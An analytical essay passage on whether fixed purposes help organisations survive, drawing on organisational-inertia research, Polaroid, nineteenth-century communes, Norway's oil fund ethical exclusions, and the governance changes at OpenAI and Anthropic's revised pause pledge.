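How a choice is presented affects how people judge it, even when the facts stay the same. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules influenced how they judged a harmful decision on its own, but when they judged two decisions side by side, they focused on the total harm instead. A hospital board that always compares several budgets may therefore consider options it would reject without much thought if each came up alone.

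### Which agents share these limits

An agent that can examine an option in private need not suffer as Robert did for hesitating. It could compare the transplant with every other use of the money and save Johnny if that still seemed best, without observers knowing it had hesitated. People may find this harder, even alone, if thinking about the trade makes them feel guilty. Tetlock and colleagues did not separate such private feelings from a wish to look good to others.

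Social pressure can also change how willing people are to fight for a value. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, supporters of an Al Qaeda associate became less willing to fight and die for certain causes after learning that their peers were less willing than they were. This happened whether or not the cause was sacred to them, although they were more outraged at their peers when it was. Agents that ignore their peers' opinions would not respond this way, and might keep fighting for longer.

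Other limits apply to programs as well as people. Any insurer that refuses to use neighbourhood risk in setting prices will lose customers to a rival that uses it. An agent with no sacred values of its own must also expect some people to become less willing to deal when offered more money.

Being watched may even be less of a problem for an agent whose goal cannot change. Observers probably dislike Robert's hesitation because it suggests he might choose the money next time. If a permanent rule required him to save the child, they would have less reason to fear this, and he could study the hospital's other needs more openly. Similarly, a shipping company with a permanent ban on arms could read a gunmaker's catalogue without alarming the ports. Psychologists could test this by repeating the experiment with a Robert who cannot refuse the transplant.

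## The record of organisations with fixed purposes

Founders have often tried to bind whole organisations to a fixed purpose, whereas psychologists can only imagine a person bound in this way. Founders usually put the purpose in writing, so a historian can see when it changed and whether the organisation outlived its rivals. But historians rarely find two otherwise similar organisations of which only one has a fixed purpose. Organisations also tend to change when they are already in trouble, so it is hard to tell whether a change caused a failure or came too late to prevent it.

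### Why selection might favour organisations that change little

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that competition tends to favour organisations that resist change. Customers, lenders and employees prefer organisations that deliver the same quality on time, which Hannan and Freeman called reliability. They also want accountability, which *Organizational Ecology* describes as an organisation's ability to document and reconstruct how it reached its decisions. An organisation can offer both only if it does roughly the same things in the same way from year to year. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) explain that, in this theory, formal goals and standard routines keep an organisation's structure stable. These goals and routines also make the structure hard to change, so the organisations that survive tend to be rigid.

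Hannan and Freeman thought an organisation could add a department fairly safely, but that changing its core was much more dangerous. They defined the core as the organisation's stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and marketing strategy. People give money and work to an organisation partly because of its stated goals. If the hospital company repealed its hospital clause, employees who had accepted low pay for the sake of the hospitals might leave before the company could replace them. The remaining staff would have to learn new routines, and for a while the company would be as likely to fail as a new one.

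Rigid organisations can outlast flexible ones because reorganising raises the risk of failure. Suppose 1,000 firms never reorganise and another 1,000 do so every fifth year. Every firm has a 5% risk of failure in an ordinary year, and the risk rises to 15% in a year of reorganisation. After 50 years, about 77 of the firms that never reorganise and 25 of the others remain. Rigid firms now make up three quarters of the survivors, although no firm has become more rigid. The firms that reorganise would survive at a higher rate only if reorganising cut their risk in ordinary years from 5% to less than 2.3%.

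*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) develops the argument formally. Its main theorem is that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population of organisations. Selection for inertia is stronger when an organisation's parts depend on each other in intricate ways and when its structure is hard to see into. Managers in such organisations are more likely to begin a change without knowing what else they will have to alter.

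This is a reason to expect a stable purpose to help in competition, but it applies equally to stable technology. Hannan and Freeman would have warned the hospital company about switching to steel ships as well as about repealing its clause. The theory therefore gives little support to the idea that the best competitor has a fixed goal and flexible methods. It also does not imply that any particular rigid organisation will last. When conditions change quickly, new organisations may replace the old ones, so the population adapts even though few existing organisations change.

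### A thousand Finnish newspapers

*Resetting the Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) tested the theory on 1,011 Finnish newspapers from 1771 to 1963. The newspapers had much to adapt to, as Finland passed from Swedish to Russian rule and then became independent. The study estimated how changing affected a newspaper's hazard of failure, which is the chance that a newspaper still in business will close in the next short period.

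A change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of closing, as Hannan and Freeman had predicted. The increase then faded, so a newspaper that survived the first few years could eventually benefit from having changed. The risk rose more for older newspapers than for young ones. The study's title suggests why. Suppose a new newspaper has a 10% chance of closing in its next year, a five-year-old one 8% and a fifty-year-old one 2%. If a change returns both older newspapers to the risk of a new one, it adds 2 percentage points to the five-year-old's risk and 8 to the fifty-year-old's.

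A newspaper that had changed was also more likely to make the same type of change again soon afterwards. Its staff had learned how to do it, and people who might have resisted had perhaps already left. An organisation that amends its purpose once may therefore find it easier to do so again, which would worry a founder more than the risk of closure.

These results are good evidence that change can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that a newspaper should keep its purpose. Papers with falling sales had more reason to change and were also more likely to close, so some of those that changed might have closed anyway. The effect on the risk of closure also varied with the type of change. A paper can alter its layout or publishing schedule without changing its purpose, but a socialist paper that turns conservative has lost its purpose. An average over many kinds of change therefore does not show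 how abandoning a purpose affects the risk of closure.

### Polaroid and the profit on film

Polaroid is an example of the opposite danger. Its founder, Edwin Land, invented a camera that produced a finished print within about a minute. The company sold its cameras cheaply and made its profit on the film. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines how Polaroid responded when photography became digital.

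By 1989 Polaroid was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging, and by 1992 it had a working prototype digital camera with a much higher resolution than its rivals' cameras. But it did not launch a digital camera until 1996, when about forty other firms were already in the market, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Tripsas and Gavetti traced the delay to senior managers' belief that a photography company makes its money on film or some other supply that customers keep buying. These managers funded research into new technology but resisted products that did not fit this business model. They preferred a digital camera with a built-in printer, because customers would have to keep buying material for the prints. Some managers hired from electronics companies disagreed, but they could not change the strategy.

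Polaroid's senior managers made an understandable mistake in favouring film over digital cameras. Suppose Polaroid makes nothing on a film camera, but its owner buys ten packs of film a year for five years and Polaroid makes $8 on each pack. The customer is worth $400, while selling her a digital camera would make $100 once. A manager who compares these figures will choose film. But if a rival sells her a digital camera, she will stop buying film whatever Polaroid does, so Polaroid's choice is between making $100 and making nothing.

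Polaroid's managers defended film because they thought it was more profitable. If they had valued instant prints for their own sake, they might have accepted lower profits to keep making them. Their goal of making money would have favoured selling digital cameras sooner, so the obstacle was their fixed belief that film was the better means to that goal. The case resembles that of the founder with the wooden ships, except that no charter bound Polaroid to film, and its directors could have dropped it at any meeting.

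The Polaroid case therefore shows that freedom to revise everything is of little use to people who do not see what needs revising, not that fixed terminal goals are a handicap. Giovanni Gavetti, who co-wrote the study, later saw a similar problem in American health care. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, he recalled meeting hospital chief executives who had to adapt to a system that emphasised the health of whole populations more. A hospital that has always made its money by treating the sick may struggle to make money by keeping people well, even if its purpose has always been health.

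Some failures blamed on inertia may have other causes. Kodak, another film company that failed to make the transition, became a standard example of underestimating digital photography. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) describes a much longer effort to prepare than that account suggests. A company can foresee a change, spend heavily on it and still fail because the new business is less profitable or its old skills are worth less. A different goal or more openness to change would not necessarily save such a company.

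### Communes with demanding rules

Polaroid's managers kept to their business model because they expected it to be profitable, whereas members of a religious commune may keep to a rule that is plainly burdensome. In the nineteenth century, many American communes required their members to give up their possessions, avoid certain foods or clothes, limit contact with outsiders or stay celibate. Such demanding rules may help a commune that shares its income to solve the problem of people who eat but do not work.

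Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of 83 of these communes and counted the burdensome requirements each imposed. Religious communes with more requirements tended to last longer. Among secular communes, the number of requirements made no clear difference. These results partly support costly signalling theory, in which people show others their commitment to a group by accepting burdensome rules.

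The difference between religious and secular communes might be partly due to how fixed their rules are. A secular commune has to justify a ban on coffee by its effects, and members can argue that the ban is not working. Members who believe that God forbade coffee have less to argue about. If this explains the difference, a rule helps more when nobody expects it to change. But Sosis and Bressler measured how demanding the rules were, not whether members could amend them, so their data cannot confirm this explanation.

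Selection could also produce these results without making anyone more cooperative. Sosis (2003), in *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?*, argued that a ritual can be demanding enough to stop free-riders from joining. Suppose 100 people want to join a commune, and 60 of them will work hard. Strict rules put off a quarter of the hard workers and three quarters of the others. The commune then has 45 hard workers and 10 others, so hard workers make up 82% of its members, compared with 60% of the people who wanted to join. A group that forced the same rules on people who could not leave would gain nothing from this selection.

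The link may also run in the other direction, since a commune that lasts eighty years has more time to add rules than one that collapses after two. Historians are also likely to know more about the rules of the commune that lasted. Communes whose members already trusted each other may have been able to demand more of them without losing them.

Later evidence makes religion itself look less important. Bader, Mencken and Parker analysed 454 modern American communes in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they took other differences into account. Earlier researchers had usually not made such adjustments. Communes were more likely to survive if they had more members, owned their land and had already lasted a long time. The study covers a different century from Sosis and Bressler's and mainly tests the effect of religion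 rather than the number of requirements, so it doesn't refute their findings. But it does suggest that part of the older religious communes' advantage may have come from their size or their land.

Some rules harm the group they hold together. The Shakers, a Christian sect, required celibacy and kept several of their communes going for more than a century. Converting adults and taking in children were their only ways to replace members who died, and only a handful of Shakers remain today. Celibacy may have helped them work together, but it made their long-term survival much harder.

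### What an ethical constraint cost the Norwegian fund

Norway's oil fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, makes it possible to measure the financial cost of a constraint. The fund invests abroad and is worth about $2.1 trillion. Its managers must seek the highest possible return after costs, but they must also avoid companies that contribute to serious unethical conduct. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, treats this second rule as a side constraint that limits the fund's investments rather than as a second source of profit.

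Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs the fund, estimates what the rule costs by comparing the fund's benchmark share index with the same index with the excluded companies added back. According to its *Responsible investment 2024*, the index with exclusions returned 0.98 percentage points less in total between 2006 and the end of 2024. That is about 0.01 percentage points a year.

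| Reason for exclusion | Companies | Value in the index if not excluded (billion kroner) | Effect on yearly return, 2006–2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain weapons | 16 | 151 | −0.03 |
| Tobacco | 18 | 77 | −0.01 |
| Coal | 66 | 90 | 0.00 |
| Cannabis | 4 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Severe environmental damage | 28 | 42 | +0.02 |
| Violations of rights in war or conflict | 14 | 8 | 0.00 |
| Other human rights violations | 10 | 4 | 0.00 |
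| Greenhouse gas emissions | 4 | 11 | 0.00 |
| Other conduct | 11 | 8 | 0.00 |
| All exclusions | 171 | 392 | −0.01 |

The rule against certain weapons cost the most. Excluding companies for severe environmental damage raised the return, because those companies did worse than the rest of the market. A constraint can therefore be profitable even if it was imposed for other reasons.

A loss of 0.01 percentage points a year would make very little difference even over a century. A fund growing by 4.99% a year would end up only about 1% smaller than an unrestricted fund growing by 5%. The weapons rule alone would leave a fund about 3% smaller.

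However, the estimate depends on the period. Chief Investment Officer's *Tobacco, Weapons Exclusions Reduce Norway Fund's Returns* describes an earlier estimate that put the total loss over twelve years at 1.6 percentage points. In 2024 alone, the exclusions added 0.30 points, and even the weapons rule helped. With effects this small, a few good or bad years for one industry can change the estimate.

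An investor that follows a rule like this also gives up less than most competitors do. If it cannot buy shares in a tobacco company, it can buy shares in a food company that investors expect to do about as well, whereas the shipping company in pirate waters has no substitute for guns. The excluded companies made up only about 3% of the value of the fund's shares. If they had made up 15% of the index and returned 5 points a year more than the rest, the fund would have returned 0.75 points a year less than the index. After a century, it would be about half as large as an unrestricted fund growing by 5% a year.

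Norway can still change the rule before that happens. In 2025, the Council on Ethics, which advises the central bank on exclusions, published recommendations about the machinery maker Caterpillar and several Israeli banks, among others. Parliament then ordered the fund to postpone ethics-related decisions for almost a year while a committee reviewed the rules. Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant's 'Ethical' Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament* reports that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said Norway had to balance the principles behind the fund. The committee's report is due by 15 October 2026. According to a report for the trade union confederation LO (2026), Stoltenberg has said that new rules from 2027 will be based on international standards for responsible business.

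The 0.01 points measure what the rule's content cost under the conditions of those 19 years, but not what it would cost to make the rule permanent. That would depend on whether the excluded companies ever became a large part of the market and whether Norwegians would then want to relax the rule.

### OpenAI's mission and its legal structure

The oil fund would survive a bad rule because no rival can take its customers. AI companies face much stronger pressure from rivals, and two of them began with unusual promises about how they would compete. These promises concern conduct and legal structure, so they are only indirect evidence about the companies' terminal goals.

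OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to benefit humanity without needing to make money for investors. Its 2018 charter promised that if another careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary controlled by the non-profit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing and could not raise that much as a charity.

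In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board formally answered only to the mission, but it could not enforce its decision against employees and investors whose help the company needed.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The non-profit would have held shares but lost control. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Former employees, law professors and AI researchers objected in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain* (2025), which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to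 protect the non-profit's control. OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025. The structure it completed that October removed the caps on profit but let the non-profit keep the power to appoint the company's directors. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also received about 26% of the shares.

OpenAI says that its mission stayed the same while its legal structure, a means to that mission, changed. It argues that a company that cannot afford computers will not build the technology whose benefits it wants to spread. Critics reply that the original structure existed to protect the mission from this kind of financial pressure, and that each change removed part of the protection. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management, pointed out in *The Conversation* in 2026 that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings had also changed. The older version included the phrase "safely benefits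 humanity", and the newer one omits "safely". This is weak evidence of a new goal, since the newer wording closely resembles the 2018 charter, which discusses safety at length.

OpenAI survived changes to its forms of authority that Hannan and Freeman would have considered dangerous. But it was young, and the Finnish newspapers suggest that such changes do less harm to young organisations. A single success is also not much evidence against the theory, especially when investors were so eager to fund the industry. OpenAI's repeated restructuring resembles the newspapers' tendency to repeat the same type of change, but the company's growing need for capital explains it just as well.

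### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of helping the world make a safe transition to powerful AI. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Later versions allowed it to lower its standards if a rival reached dangerous capabilities without similar safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

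Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models. This argument may well be right about a pause that nobody else joins. If four companies are building equally dangerous systems and one stops, the danger from the other three remains, and the company that stopped has less money for safety research and less influence over regulation.

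Critics saw a promise that lasted only until it became a burden. The publication Transformer titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI systems, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The revision also affects Anthropic's future promises. Schelling's house buyer gained from his bet only because he could not easily cancel it, whereas rivals or regulators who were relying on Anthropic's pledge now know that the company could cancel it on its own.

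The pledge was a means to safety, so dropping it is compatible with an unchanged terminal goal. It is equally compatible with a goal that has drifted towards growth, because directors who wanted growth would also have dropped it and could have given the same reasons. The same is true of OpenAI's restructuring. A company is also a group of people rather than a single agent, so its founders, employees and investors may support the same decision for different reasons. A change in their relative power can alter what the company does without anyone changing their mind.

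Both cases show that competition puts pressure on costly promises that a company is free to revise, but they do not show what would have happened to a company that could not revise them. It might have fallen behind, or it might have attracted employees, customers or government support that its rivals could not get.

Anthropic's reason for the change suggests a test. If the company dropped the pledge only because a lone pause would achieve nothing, it should be willing to pause when it has a large lead or when its rivals credibly agree to stop too. A company that mainly wanted to grow would find a reason to continue in either case.
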